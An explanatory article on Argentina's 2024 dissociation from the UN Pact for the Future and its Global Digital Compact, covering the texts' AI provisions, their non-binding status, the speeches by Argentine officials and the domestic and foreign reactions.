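# Argentina's 2024 dissociation from the UN Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact

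## What did the UN adopt in September 2024, and what does it mean to dissociate from it?

The Pact for the Future is a declaration of 56 actions that the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted in New York on 22 September 2024. It covers subjects from poverty to outer space, and its main commitments on artificial intelligence are in its first annex, the Global Digital Compact. Argentina announced on the day of adoption that it dissociated itself from the Pact, and its representative put this on the Assembly's record on 7 October. In UN usage, a state dissociates itself by declaring that it does not share in the consensus on all or part of an adopted text. The effect of such a declaration depends on what the text required of states and on the UN's meaning of "consensus", which is weaker than the ordinary one.

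### The Pact and how states negotiated it

The Pact grew out of *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report in which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Summit of the Future. The Assembly set the ground rules for the summit in 2022 in resolution 76/307. Germany and Namibia then led the talks on the Pact, Sweden and Zambia led those on the Global Digital Compact, and the Netherlands and Jamaica led those on the second annex, a Declaration on Future Generations. The negotiations took about a year and a half.

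The UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) contains 56 actions in five chapters. The first chapter, on sustainable development and its financing, is mostly a promise to speed up the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 plan with 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The second covers peace and security, including a renewed commitment to a world without nuclear weapons. The third covers science, technology and digital cooperation, and the fourth covers young people and future generations. The fifth, with 19 of the actions, covers international institutions, and in it member states call for a more representative Security Council and reform of the international financial system. *Pacto del Futuro* (2024), an explainer by the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, describes the document as 56 points that make up a vision and a plan of action.

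Many of the later objections concerned how the texts were negotiated. The lead countries wrote a draft, heard comments and wrote another, without having delegations go through the text line by line. Late in the process they used a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected to the Compact during this procedure, according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, an article by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. States could record their views on the adopted texts on 7 October, at the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024). Pakistan, speaking there for 16 countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, asked that this way of working set no precedent, but South Africa praised "intensive and transparent" negotiations in which everyone had been able to speak.

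Governments that supported the Pact did not get everything they wanted either. Switzerland regretted that the text no longer included an action on intellectual property or one on climate and security, though it said the vast majority of states had accepted the latter. Egypt and South Africa found the passages on nuclear disarmament too weak. Russia and Venezuela made the sharpest procedural complaint, that states had never agreed the texts by consensus before the summit, as resolution 76/307 required. On the day of adoption, Russia and several allies proposed an amendment, which the Assembly decided not to take up (United Nations, 2024).

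### What the Global Digital Compact contains on AI

AI governance is the last of the Compact's five objectives. The other four cover digital divides, the digital economy, a safe and open online space, and data governance. Under the AI objective, states recognise a need for a balanced, risk-based approach that involves all countries, especially developing ones, and they commit to two new initiatives within the UN.

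The Scientific Panel on AI is a group of independent experts from several disciplines and all world regions who assess AI's effects, risks and opportunities from the available evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and other interested parties discuss how to govern AI, held alongside existing UN conferences. The Compact left the creation of both to the General Assembly. In it, states asked the Assembly's President to name two countries, one developed and one developing, to lead talks on the terms, which the Assembly adopted in August 2025. The Compact gives neither the Panel nor the Dialogue any power to license, inspect or forbid an AI system. The United States, which supported the Compact, told the Assembly on 7 October that nothing in it mandated a new UN office on AI and that it would not favour one.

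Much of the AI chapter concerns money and skills. States promise partnerships to help developing countries train people and gain access to open models, data and computing power. They also ask the Secretary-General for options for "innovative voluntary financing" of this work, taking into account a proposal for a global AI fund from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that Guterres had convened. Two weeks later, delegations already read the passage differently. The European Union called the fund only one potential option. Cuba wanted concrete proposals for it without delay, arguing that countries of the global South would otherwise miss the benefits of the technology.

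The chapter covers non-military AI. The Pact itself addresses weapons in action 27, on new technologies in peace and security. Commenting on that action, Austria pointed to the separate group of government experts working on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The Compact deals more with the internet, and particularly the companies that run large parts of it, than with AI. States commit to drawing up national policies for children's online safety and to teaching people how to judge what they read online. They also call on technology companies to respect human rights, to be more open about how they moderate and recommend content, and to give researchers access to data while protecting users' privacy. They ask social media platforms to give users a way to report abuse. They urge companies whose products generate content with AI to counter harms such as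 hate speech and to make the material recognisable, for instance with labels or watermarks.

States "commit" to act themselves but "call on" companies, which took no part in the adoption and have no obligations to the Assembly. A government worried about free speech can still object that such calls encourage other governments to pressure platforms. Iran raised the opposite objection, telling the Assembly that the responsibilities of large technology companies and cross-border platforms towards users and national regulators needed to be clearer.

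States also disagreed over who should govern digital technology, including AI. Australia held that companies, experts and civil society must be involved as well as governments, and regretted that the Compact did not go further in that direction. Russia saw the Compact's passages on this as an attempt to put non-governmental organisations on a level with states. China welcomed the Compact as a political signal for a leading UN role in AI governance, while Britain preferred UN bodies to complement work under way elsewhere. All of these governments could accept a scientific panel and a dialogue, partly because the Compact left so much about both to be decided later.

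### Why none of it is legally binding

The Pact is General Assembly resolution 79/1. Assembly resolutions count as recommendations to member states, according to guidelines from UNITAR, the UN's training institute. The Pact has no signatories, unlike a treaty, which binds a state once that state has consented to it, usually by signature and ratification. The annexes are part of the same resolution and have the same status.

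Governments that agree on little else agreed that the Pact is not legally binding. The United States stated that the Pact and its annexes neither create nor change rights or obligations under international law. Venezuela called the Pact "a mere political declaration", and Iran classed the summit's outcome documents as voluntary instruments. Britain made a similar point about the Declaration on Future Generations. The Swiss delegate went further, telling the Assembly that the Pact contained no reforms already decided and that it was up to member states to choose which ideas to pursue and to negotiate each one.

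The text still has practical force in three ways. It gives tasks to the Secretary-General and other UN officials, who carry them out whether or not every government approves. It schedules reviews, including one of the whole Pact when the General Assembly's eighty-third session opens in 2028. It also supplies wording that diplomats can reuse, which they call "agreed language". Once states have accepted a phrase, it is easier to put into the next document, because a delegation that resists it must explain what has changed.

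A request for information in the Argentine Chamber of Deputies (2024) also distinguished between legal and political effects. Its sponsors wrote that a non-binding text does not legally oblige a state to carry out the actions in it, but that rejecting it sends a political message that the country does not share the principles of the Pact and the 2030 Agenda. IHU Unisinos (2024), the publication of an institute at a Brazilian Jesuit university, likewise wrote that Argentina's rejection had no immediate legal consequences but could affect the country's part in global debates on subjects such as sustainable development. This forecast concerns Argentina's influence in those debates, since no rule bars a dissociating state from taking part.

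### Adoption by consensus

The UN's catalogue lists the General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) as "Adopted without vote". Under this procedure, the presiding officer asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the draft, and the Assembly adopts it if no delegation asks for a vote. There is therefore no list of states for and against.

Consensus has little basis in the General Assembly's rules of procedure. In a note on its working methods, the secretariat of the UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL (2007), pointed out that the main part of the rules deals only with voting. The word "consensus" appears in an annex, in a special committee's conclusions that the Assembly approved in 1971. The committee found consensus desirable where it helps to settle differences in a lasting way, but added that it must not prejudice the right of every member state to set out its view in full.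 A state that dissociates from a text is using that right. A government that wants to stop a text can insist on a vote, but it then needs enough votes to defeat it, so consensus gives no single state a veto.

The trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, works under the same rules and has had cases similar to those of 2024. In 1987 France let a recommendation on a draft convention pass by consensus, said that this did not prejudice its position on the convention itself, and asked for its statement to appear in full in the report. In 1973 several states expressed reservations about one paragraph of a decision on commercial arbitration. The commission still adopted the decision and reported it as unanimous. African governments then protested that there had been no consensus on that paragraph. UNCITRAL's secretariat concluded that reservations had not blocked adoption. They did lead to a disagreement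 over how to describe the result, which Nicaragua revived on 7 October 2024 when it argued that a text adopted without a vote does not necessarily have everyone's consent.

### What a dissociation does

Most delegations explained their positions on 7 October, 15 days after the Pact was adopted, and nothing they said could undo the adoption. A dissociation distances one government from the text, to whatever extent that government chooses. It does not remove any paragraph from the resolution or stop UN officials from acting on one.

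Türkiye's dissociation was narrow. It praised the Pact as a whole but dissociated itself from the references to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty on maritime rights and boundaries, which it has never joined. Israel dissociated itself from the wording on "unilateral coercive measures", the UN term for sanctions that states impose without a Security Council mandate. Hungary said it had joined the consensus, then dissociated itself from one paragraph on migration in the Pact and one in the Declaration on Future Generations.

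Iran's statement was broader, listing ten paragraphs and sub-paragraphs of the Global Digital Compact that it could not accept because, in its view, each country has jurisdiction over the digital infrastructure and data on its territory. Iran added that it was not committed to any part of the documents that conflicted with its laws, religious norms or national priorities, which leaves it to decide later how far its objection extends. All ten passages are outside the AI chapter. On AI, Iran asked only that any governing mechanism respect national sovereignty and give all member states an equal part. An objection to the Compact therefore does not necessarily mean an objection to its AI provisions. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole Pact and both its annexes without naming any paragraphs.

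Delegations had no fixed wording for expressing their objections. Türkiye and Israel used the verb "disassociate", Hungary "separate", and Syria "distance", while Iran said that it could not accept certain passages. Austria's response was milder still. It disliked a paragraph on migration but joined the consensus, stating that its silence did not alter its position. Austria had abstained in the vote on the UN's 2018 compact on migration and did not want its acceptance of the new text to be read as a change of mind.

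Hungary's case best shows what a government gains from such a statement. Hungary did not endorse the 2018 migration compact and takes no part in carrying it out. When wording from that compact appeared in the Pact, Hungary's delegate could cite the earlier refusal and repeat it. Had Hungary kept quiet in 2024, others could have quoted the Pact in the next negotiation as language it had accepted. Russia, which distanced itself from the consensus on specific parts of the Pact and the Global Digital Compact, likewise said that the disputed wording must not pass automatically into other UN documents.

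UN membership rests on the Charter, not on support for a given resolution, so a state that dissociates itself keeps its seat and its vote. It can also choose which follow-up work to join. Russia offered in the same speech to work on financial reform and the digital divide, where it saw agreement. The Compact led to the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the talks on both were open to every member state on equal terms, including those that had objected to the Compact.

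## What did Argentina do, and what reasons did it give?

Argentina distanced itself from the Pact for the Future in three speeches over 15 days. Foreign Minister Diana Mondino announced the decision at the summit on 22 September 2024, President Javier Milei declared the country's dissent two days later, and Ambassador Ricardo Lagorio put the dissociation on the Assembly's record on 7 October. The Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote, so Argentina never voted against it. The only vote at the adoption concerned a Russian amendment, and Argentina did not take part.

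### The vote on Russia's amendment

When the summit opened, Russia's delegate called for the negotiations to continue. Failing that, Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua wanted to add an amendment. In it, they cited the UN Charter's principle of non-intervention in states' domestic affairs, stressed that governments make the UN's decisions, and warned against duplicated work. Congo, speaking for the African states, then proposed a no-action motion, meaning the Assembly would take no decision on the amendment. The rules allow two speakers for such a motion and two against before an immediate vote. Mexico and Cameroon spoke for it, and Venezuela and Belarus spoke against. Mexico's delegate said his country would have liked to propose amendments too, but considered the text the best result available.

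The official record, the United Nations' *3a sesión plenaria* (2024), lists 143 states for the motion, 7 against and 15 abstaining. Argentina is on none of the three lists, so it was one of 28 members that did not vote. The Pact then passed without a vote.

Argentine accounts often misreported the 143 votes as votes for the Pact. The sponsors of one proposal in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2024) wrote that 143 countries had backed the Pact and seven had voted against it. Another proposal in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2024) stated that Argentina had voted against the Pact. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) was more accurate, but it said that 143 countries had voted against the amendment, when they had voted for a motion not to consider it. Votes on the motion do not reliably show which countries supported the Pact. China and Cuba abstained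 on the motion and welcomed the Pact on 7 October, while Hungary, Israel and Türkiye voted for the motion and later dissociated themselves from parts of the text.

Argentina's absence is equally hard to interpret. Venezuela is also missing from the lists, though it had just urged everyone to vote against the motion, so a missing vote does not show what a government thought. The newspaper El Litoral, however, presented Argentina's absence as a refusal to approve the Pact. Argentina might have had reasons to hesitate. The amendment defended national sovereignty, which Mondino also invoked that day, but it came from Russia, whose invasion of Ukraine Milei called "aberrant" two days later. Neither Milei nor Lagorio explained the absence.

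### Mondino's announcement

Delegations had agreed beforehand to explain their positions in their national statements, not during the adoption, so Mondino spoke about a text that the Assembly had already adopted. Chequeado reported in *Pact for the future* (2024) that the UN had confirmed that all member states, including Argentina, adopted the Pact.

Argentina's Foreign Ministry published long extracts from the speech in *UN General Assembly* (2024). Mondino first complained about the process. She said work on the documents had begun in 2022 under another administration, and the new government had found the negotiations well advanced. She said it had still made constructive proposals, "which were not always taken into account", so Argentina would take a separate path.

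The dates only partly support Mondino's account. The Assembly set the ground rules in 2022, but Milei took office in December 2023, about halfway through the talks on the texts. In the published extracts, Mondino named none of the proposals that others had rejected, so it is difficult to judge how much Argentina had tried to change. Iran also complained about ignored proposals.

On sovereignty, Mondino argued that agendas of this kind are non-binding aspirations that each state may interpret and carry out in its own way. In support, she cited resolution 70/1, which contains the 2030 Agenda that Milei would attack two days later. Her argument is sound, but it did not make dissociation necessary. A government can join the consensus and still interpret the text in its own way, as Türkiye did when it announced that it would read one paragraph of the Declaration on Future Generations in line with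 its constitution.

Mondino's other theme was economic freedom. She said that more trade would end hunger and that respect for institutions and private property would bring development. She objected that an agenda should not consist of "mere declarations" and called many points of the Pact and its annexes "retrogressive" in relation to Argentina's new agenda. The extracts do not show which points she meant.

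She wrote on X that Argentina was dissociating itself, using the UN's own term, and that it wanted to develop without the "undue weight" of decisions foreign to its goals, according to El Marplatense's *Qué es el Pacto del Futuro*. Milei also announced the decision on X. According to El Cronista (2024), he called the document the "Pact for the Future 2045", although its title contains no year.

Lagorio and Nahuel Sotelo, the secretary for worship and civilisation, accompanied Mondino. The newspaper El Marplatense wrote that Sotelo owed his post to a plan to "dynamite" any Argentine participation in the 2030 Agenda, which it called the main target of the libertarians' cultural battle. That does not establish that Sotelo made the decision on the Pact or drafted the speech, and neither Milei nor Lagorio mentioned him.

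### Milei's dissent

Milei went much further than Mondino in his criticism when he spoke on 24 September in the general debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders. Milei (2024), in *Palabras del Presidente de la Nación Javier Milei, en el debate general*, first praised the UN's early decades, crediting it with helping to prevent another world war and letting trade flourish. He said it had since become a "Leviathan" with many tentacles that wanted to decide what every state should do and how every citizen should live.

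He placed the 2030 Agenda at the centre of this change. He called it "well-intentioned in its goals" but said it was a socialist programme of supranational government that violated sovereignty and people's rights to life, liberty and property. He saw the summit as just a continuation of the same approach. He noted that the Agenda's own promoters admitted it had failed, so he argued that the UN should ask whether the programme had been wrong from the start.

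Milei was not alone in saying that the Sustainable Development Goals were failing. Brazil, which supported the summit, warned there that they were on track to become the UN's "biggest failure", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. Supporters concluded that governments had done too little and should speed up, while Milei concluded that the goals called for the wrong policies. Either explanation would produce a low rate of success, so that rate cannot settle the disagreement.

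Much of the speech had little to do with the Pact. Milei condemned the 2020 lockdowns, Cuba's and Venezuela's seats on the Human Rights Council, the Assembly's votes against Israel, and zero-emissions policies. He also complained that the UN had failed to defend Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands. He made one sweeping charge against the Pact itself, without citing a passage to support it. He said the Pact was an attempt to dictate to poor countries what to produce and how, whom to deal with, what to eat and what to believe.

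Milei said Argentina would not support any policy that restricted individual freedoms or trade, however much consensus it had. He therefore "officially" expressed dissent from the Pact and invited the nations of the free world to join Argentina in dissenting and in creating an "agenda of freedom" for the UN. He also promised the UN firm support if it returned to its founding principles. He described the Pact as "signed" on the Sunday, though it has no signatories.

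### Lagorio's statement for the record

On 7 October, Lagorio told the UN General Assembly that Argentina "regrettably" needed to dissociate itself from the Pact "and its annexes". The Global Digital Compact is one of those annexes, so the decision clearly covers it, although Milei had not mentioned it.

Lagorio's two-paragraph statement was much gentler than the president's. He did not repeat the words "Leviathan" or "socialist", or mention the 2030 Agenda. He said Argentina valued multilateralism because it rests on consultation and gives all states the same rights and obligations. Lagorio quoted Milei's line about embracing "the ideas of freedom" and tied those ideas to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, listing the right to life, private property, and freedom of expression, religion and trade. He said Argentina was dissociating itself from the consensus "at this time" and would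 keep working on a better multilateral agenda. The words "at this time" leave room for a change of position, though he set no condition for one.

Russia also dissociated itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact, although some accounts described Argentina as the only country to do so. Russia had warned before the adoption that it would take this step if its amendment failed, and its delegate confirmed on 7 October that it had. Argentina's dissociation was broader. Lagorio made no exceptions, whereas Russia objected to particular subjects, including disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations, and accepted the Declaration on Future Generations in full.

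### How far AI figured in the reasons

Milei's speech, Lagorio's statement and the extracts from Mondino's speech contain no mention of artificial intelligence, digital technology, the internet or social media. Argentina's dissociation covers the Compact's provisions on AI because they are in an annex to the Pact, but its speakers gave no reason related to AI.

Opening the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres praised the Pact as containing the first "truly universal agreement" on the governance and risks of AI, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Several governments, including the United States and Iran, raised AI on 7 October. Lagorio chose to speak about general principles instead.

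The closest link is freedom of expression, which Milei and Lagorio both listed among the freedoms Argentina defends. It could support an objection to the Compact's calls on social media companies, but neither speaker made that connection, and such an objection would concern online content more than the scientific panel or the intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Argentina did not give opposition to AI regulation as a reason for its dissociation. That explanation came largely from others. El Litoral described the Pact as an attempt to regulate digital activity for decades to come, and CriptoNoticias, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that the Compact sought to regulate social networks and AI. Some deputies in Buenos Aires also named AI regulation among their objections. Officials may have shared this concern in private, since a two-paragraph statement does not cover all of a government's thinking.

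### Can a non-binding text impose a supranational programme?

Milei's charge fails if taken literally. A government programme needs someone who can legislate, tax or punish, and the General Assembly cannot do so inside a member state. Mondino herself had told the Assembly that such texts do not bind anyone. Russia, which disliked the Pact at least as much, called it simply a declaration, "and a very vague one". If the UN had been able to impose the 2030 Agenda, governments would also presumably have carried out more of it in nine years. At the summit, Nepal's prime minister expressed concern that only 17 per cent of its targets were on track.

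A better argument for Argentina's position is that the Pact could influence governments even without legal force. Lawyers use the term "soft" norms for non-binding statements that still shape what officials and other governments expect. Other states also took this possibility seriously. Austria joined the consensus and praised the Pact, but insisted that its wording on disarmament was not "agreed language" for later talks. Russia asked the UN Secretariat not to treat the disputed passages as guidelines for its work.

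Just before the Pact was adopted, a Secretariat official told delegations that several of its requests would cost an extra 1.5 to 1.8 million dollars in 2025, and that nobody could yet estimate the cost of the AI panel and dialogue because their terms had not been set. These sums are small for governments, but members that dissociate themselves still help pay them through their ordinary contributions.

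Milei's most concrete argument was about a "toxic" relationship between global governance and international lenders, which he said press poor countries to spend money they do not have on programmes they do not need, and so keep them in debt. This matters to Argentina, the largest debtor of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country short of dollars may have little choice but to accept a lender's conditions, so a UN recommendation could become hard to refuse if it were made a condition of a loan.

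Events at the summit make this somewhat plausible. The heads of the IMF and the World Bank both spoke there, and the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, highlighted efforts to direct 45 per cent of its funding to climate change. International lenders evidently pursue some of the UN's goals. But Milei gave no example of a loan that depended on the 2030 Agenda, and the Pact's passages on finance are mostly meant to give developing countries cheaper credit and a greater say in the institutions. The United States, which has great influence in both lenders, stated that the Pact "does not and cannot bind these independent organizations". Their boards would have to adopt any such condition themselves. Argentina could oppose it there, but its dissociation in the General Assembly would not prevent it.

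The argument about later citation is stronger, because other UN texts did refer to the Pact. In *Explicación de voto*, a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee during the session that opened in September 2025, Argentina dissociated itself from wording on the 2030 Agenda, the Pact for the Future and gender in several draft resolutions. The delegate repeated almost word for word Mondino's language about non-binding aspirations that each state may interpret for itself. Argentina could point to a refusal already on record, as Hungary could on migration.

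## How did others react?

Most of the reaction to Argentina's dissociation came from within the country and concerned sovereignty, exports and Argentina's standing abroad. Between 2024 and 2026, members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, filed at least ten drafts on the subject. Some drafts listed AI among the matters the Pact covers, but no sponsor based an argument on it.

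### Supporters in Argentina

Mayoraz, Menem and colleagues (2024) proposed that the Chamber welcome the dissociation. Nicolás Mayoraz introduced the draft (5407-D-2024), and 14 deputies co-signed it, including Martín Menem, the Chamber's president. They conceded that opposing the Pact's noble goals might look absurd at first, but argued that the measures under those goals interfered in Argentine policy. The measures they listed include AI regulation, rules for social media, pressure on companies to reveal users' private information and controls on "hate speech". They also listed a global carbon tax, loans that depend on compliance with the 2030 Agenda, indigenous land rights, gender quotas and abortion.

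The sponsors cite the Pact only as a whole, so readers cannot match their objections to specific paragraphs. Their objection about hate speech has a recognisable basis in the Global Digital Compact, which urges companies to counter such speech. Their objection about private information is hard to support, since the Compact asks companies to give researchers data while protecting users' privacy. The sponsors do not explain what they mean by AI regulation. The panel and the dialogue in the Compact's AI chapter cannot regulate anyone, so this objection makes sense only as a concern about what they might lead to.

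Five deputies submitted another draft, 5522-D-2024, to the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2024). Four of them had also signed Mayoraz's. They praised the speeches by Milei and Mondino and did not mention AI. They based their legal argument on subsidiarity, the principle that international bodies should step in only where a state fails to protect rights itself. They quoted the jurist Horacio Rosatti on a state's power to check whether an international rule or decision conflicts with its constitution before applying it at home. The Pact contains no binding rule to check, and the sponsors accepted this when they commended Mondino for calling such agendas non-binding.

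The farm news site Bichos de Campo called the decision great news for agriculture. It quoted the Pact's call for substantial cuts in methane emissions by 2030 and considered this a direct threat to cattle farming. It praised the aim of conserving ecosystems, but complained that such language had already led to bans on production across vast areas.

Farmers disagreed about the Pact. According to El Cronista, leading exporters of soya and vegetable oils leaned towards it because they thought they could comply with few changes to production, while other farm groups flatly rejected it. The newspaper expected European rules in line with the 2030 Agenda to become trade barriers. Dissociation does not protect farmers from these barriers, because a buyer's import rules apply regardless of Argentina's position at the UN. Argentina had also offered to follow the standards of the OECD, an organisation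 of mostly rich countries that it wants to join. El Cronista pointed out that this would mean tracing products and no longer selling Europe anything from deforested land.

### Foreign reactions and Milei's invitation

The warmest praise abroad came from American conservatives. *Truth-Telling at Turtle Bay* (2024), a blog post published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compared Milei's speech with US ambassador Daniel P. Moynihan's famous 1975 attack on a UN resolution that equated Zionism with racism. The blogger admired the speech as a whole, regretted that it had received almost no attention, and called the Pact "grandiose". The post does not discuss the Compact or AI.

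The Blaze, a conservative outlet, described Milei as telling the UN to "shove" its "socialist" Pact. It also altered a quotation from him by inserting "the pact" in brackets as the subject of a sentence about the 2030 Agenda. The charge of socialism fits his view of both texts, but he made it against the 2030 Agenda.

Milei invited the free world to join Argentina's dissent, Fox News reported, but no government appears to have accepted. The states that distanced themselves from parts of the Pact on 7 October gave their own reasons, and some, such as Russia and Iran, were unlikely to be the allies Milei sought. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, also defended free speech and private property at the Assembly, according to Global Voices' *Progress or freedom* (2024), but this did not amount to rejecting the Pact. At the G20 summit in November 2024, Argentina still hoped other nations would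 embrace its "agenda of freedom", El Cronista reported.

Two Latin American presidents criticised Milei's ideas but did not address his objection to the Pact. Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva warned against ultraliberals who made the region's difficulties worse. Colombia's Gustavo Petro mocked Milei's slogan, "Long live freedom, damn it!", saying it meant freedom for the richest 1 per cent. López São Miguel (2024) reported on the Spanish news site elDiario that Petro spoke before Milei, while Global Voices implied that he spoke afterwards. If Petro spoke first, he cannot have been answering Milei's speech, although Mondino had announced the dissociation two days before it.

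UN Secretary-General António Guterres does not appear to have replied publicly to Milei. The UN's known comment was its confirmation to Chequeado about the adoption.

### Whose side was Argentina on?

Critics in Argentina often objected to the countries with which the decision had aligned it. Marisa Bircher, a former foreign trade secretary, told El Cronista that Argentina would now have to explain what it had in common with Venezuela, Russia and Iran. Stolbizer, Fein and Cobos wrote in a draft resolution that the decision had placed Argentina alongside such governments, and that this was neither accidental nor neutral.

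Government spokesmen called it "a lie" that Argentina had sided with Russia and North Korea, according to a lawyer's opinion article in La Nación, *Entre el aislamiento internacional y un horizonte sostenible*. They described the decision as an act of sovereignty that would make the country a world leader. The lawyer found this view dangerously illusory and predicted isolation.

The comparison with Russia is weak evidence of Argentina's motives. Critics based it largely on a vote that Argentina had missed, and Milei had condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The spokesmen's claim to leadership is also weak, because no other government followed Argentina. A trade specialist whom El Cronista did not name made a better argument against the government by pointing out that the Western countries Milei wanted as allies were the ones promoting this agenda.

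The opposition deputy Roxana Monzón (2025) argued that governments of several parties had supported multilateral cooperation for more than 40 years, and that this had earned Argentina influence, including its first presidency of the UN Human Rights Council in 2022. The sponsors of 5522-D-2024, by contrast, emphasised that voters had elected Milei with more than 54 per cent of the vote on a programme that broke with earlier governments. An election gives a president authority to change foreign policy, but it doesn't show whether the change will reduce Argentina's influence, which was Monzón's concern.

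### The dispute over trade, loans and the Falklands

Héctor Torres, a former Argentine representative at the International Monetary Fund, made the most careful argument that dissociation would harm Argentina. On X, he urged Milei not to use the UN speech to distance himself from the international community. He told El Cronista he doubted that a UN speech would influence private trade decisions, but he was more worried about governments. He said low-income countries receive aid for the goals in the 2030 Agenda and the Pact, and their votes count when the UN discusses Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands (Malvinas).

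El Cronista added that dozens of Caribbean and Pacific countries are among those most exposed to global warming, and that each has the same vote as a great power. Argentina would lose support this way only if some of them changed their position on a territorial dispute because of Argentina's stance on a different subject. Neither Torres nor the newspaper named a country that had threatened to do so.

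Torres also feared that Argentina had given "ammunition" to European opponents of a trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc that includes Argentina. Opponents may have used Argentina's position in their campaigns, but the two sides announced in December 2024 that they had concluded their negotiations.

Miguel Ponce, who heads a foreign trade research centre, claimed more broadly that every decision that runs against the direction of the world affects Argentine exports. He did not say which buyers would react or how. The unnamed trade specialist disagreed, saying that staying out of the Pact did not exclude Argentina from anything and that joining would not have brought great opportunities. The specialist's view fits a non-binding text better. Even the members of the Argentine Chamber of Deputies who asked the government to account for its decision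 accepted that it had no direct implications for trade. One of them, Margarita Stolbizer, also signed the drafts that warned of a "real obstacle" to the Mercosur agreement. These two positions are compatible only if the damage comes through politics, as Torres had argued.

The economist Mercedes D'Alessandro told López São Miguel that the Inter-American Development Bank might have less reason to finance programmes against hunger in a country that would not pursue the Pact's goals. She cited no cancelled loan. El Cronista reported that Argentina joined Brazil's Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty at the G20 summit but objected to three paragraphs on the 2030 Agenda. Argentina was thus willing to cooperate on hunger without endorsing the Agenda, though a lender could still prefer a country that did both.

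Several critics also thought the decision could harm Argentina's application to join the OECD. Cobos, de Loredo and colleagues (2024) asked the government whether it would, and argued that a candidate should support agreements of this kind. Türkiye, Israel and Hungary, all OECD members, dissociated themselves from parts of the Pact, so membership does not require full agreement with it. However, Argentina's refusal was much broader, and unlike those three countries, it needs the goodwill of existing members to join.

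### Unease among diplomats

El Cronista reported that career diplomats considered the decision a mistake and feared that it put the posts of ambassadors and trade attachés abroad at risk. The newspaper did not name the diplomats or explain how a post would be lost. Diplomats also had an unresolved pay dispute with the ministry at the time. Monzón added that Mondino had instructed embassies not to take on responsibilities connected with the 2030 Agenda or attend events about it.

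Milei responded by demanding loyalty. Weeks after his UN speech, he warned that diplomats who could not take on the challenges of the new course should step aside, El Cronista reported. He then dismissed Mondino after Argentina voted at the UN against the US embargo on Cuba. The dismissal sent "shivers" through the diplomatic ranks, according to ABC News' *In Milei's latest drastic move, Argentina is sole UN holdout voting 'no'*. Milei also promised to purge the ministry of "traitors to the country" who had strayed from his positions, which included rejecting the Pact.

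### The empty chair and the drafts in Congress

La Nación (2024), in an editorial headed *Pacto del futuro*, took a middle position. It said Argentina should not accept demands that were not among its priorities, but advised against leaving an "empty chair" in global discussions, even if the country attended only to reject proposals or suggest others. Ricardo López Murphy, Stolbizer and Oscar Agost Carreño used the same image in their request to the government.

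Argentina's representatives spoke at the summit and again on 7 October, so the criticism that it left its chair empty is not literally true. The criticism is fairer if it is about how Argentina took part. Argentina never told the Assembly which paragraphs it wanted to change, so other governments had little to negotiate about.

López Murphy and colleagues wanted to know how the government had reached its decision. They asked whether it had told UN officials beforehand, whether the Foreign Ministry had written a report, and whether anyone had consulted the defence, security and justice ministries or considered proposing an amendment. They accepted that the constitution leaves foreign relations to the president, but it also entitles the Chamber to ask for information.

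The other opposition drafts ranged from questions to condemnation. In one at Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, 15 deputies led by Julio Cobos rejected the decision not to vote. In a companion draft, they asked for the reasons for the decision and its likely effects. Stolbizer and colleagues asked what the government had considered about the Mercosur agreement and whether any country had reproached the government. Their other draft called for a "rectification or clarification". Monzón wanted the government to reverse the decision.

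None of these drafts could have undone the dissociation, since the deputies could only state an opinion or make a request. Monzón's first draft, 5473-D-2024, lapsed, and so did the copy she filed in 2025. Monzón (2026) submitted the text a third time. There is no sign that the Chamber acted on any of the others, including the two that praised the government. Those from 2024 have probably lapsed too.

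### The missing debate about AI

The critics who mentioned AI said little about what Argentina stood to lose. La Nación's editorial called the Compact's AI chapter enormously important without saying why. Monzón gave slightly more detail, describing AI as a possible threat to democracy and human rights and noting the plan for an international scientific group. Her 2026 draft repeats this passage unchanged and still presents the group as a promise, although the Scientific Panel on AI already existed by then.

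In an article for CEPA, a US think tank that works on Europe, the AI and digital policy expert Anda Bologa wrote that Russia and Argentina had endangered efforts to preserve an open internet by dissociating themselves from the Compact. She saw Argentina's step as a sign of wide unease in the global South about losing national autonomy, and warned that the consensus behind the Compact could collapse if other countries followed.

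Bologa's pairing of Argentina with Russia is misleading, because Russia has long wanted more state control over the internet, whereas Argentina gave no reason related to digital policy. Argentina also does not represent the global South on this subject. Cuba, for example, wanted the Compact's proposals on AI funding to move faster. The collapse Bologa feared had not happened by August 2025, when the General Assembly created both AI bodies.

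Digital-rights groups commented on the Compact but apparently not on Argentina's dissociation from it. Twenty-two organisations and two individual experts signed the joint statement in ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. They welcomed the Compact's adoption but criticised its weak wording on surveillance, encryption and internet shutdowns, and said the negotiators had not involved civil society properly. They wanted stronger human-rights commitments, while Argentina's supporters in Congress feared too much regulation. AI researchers also appear not to have examined what Argentina's refusal meant for the Compact's AI provisions.

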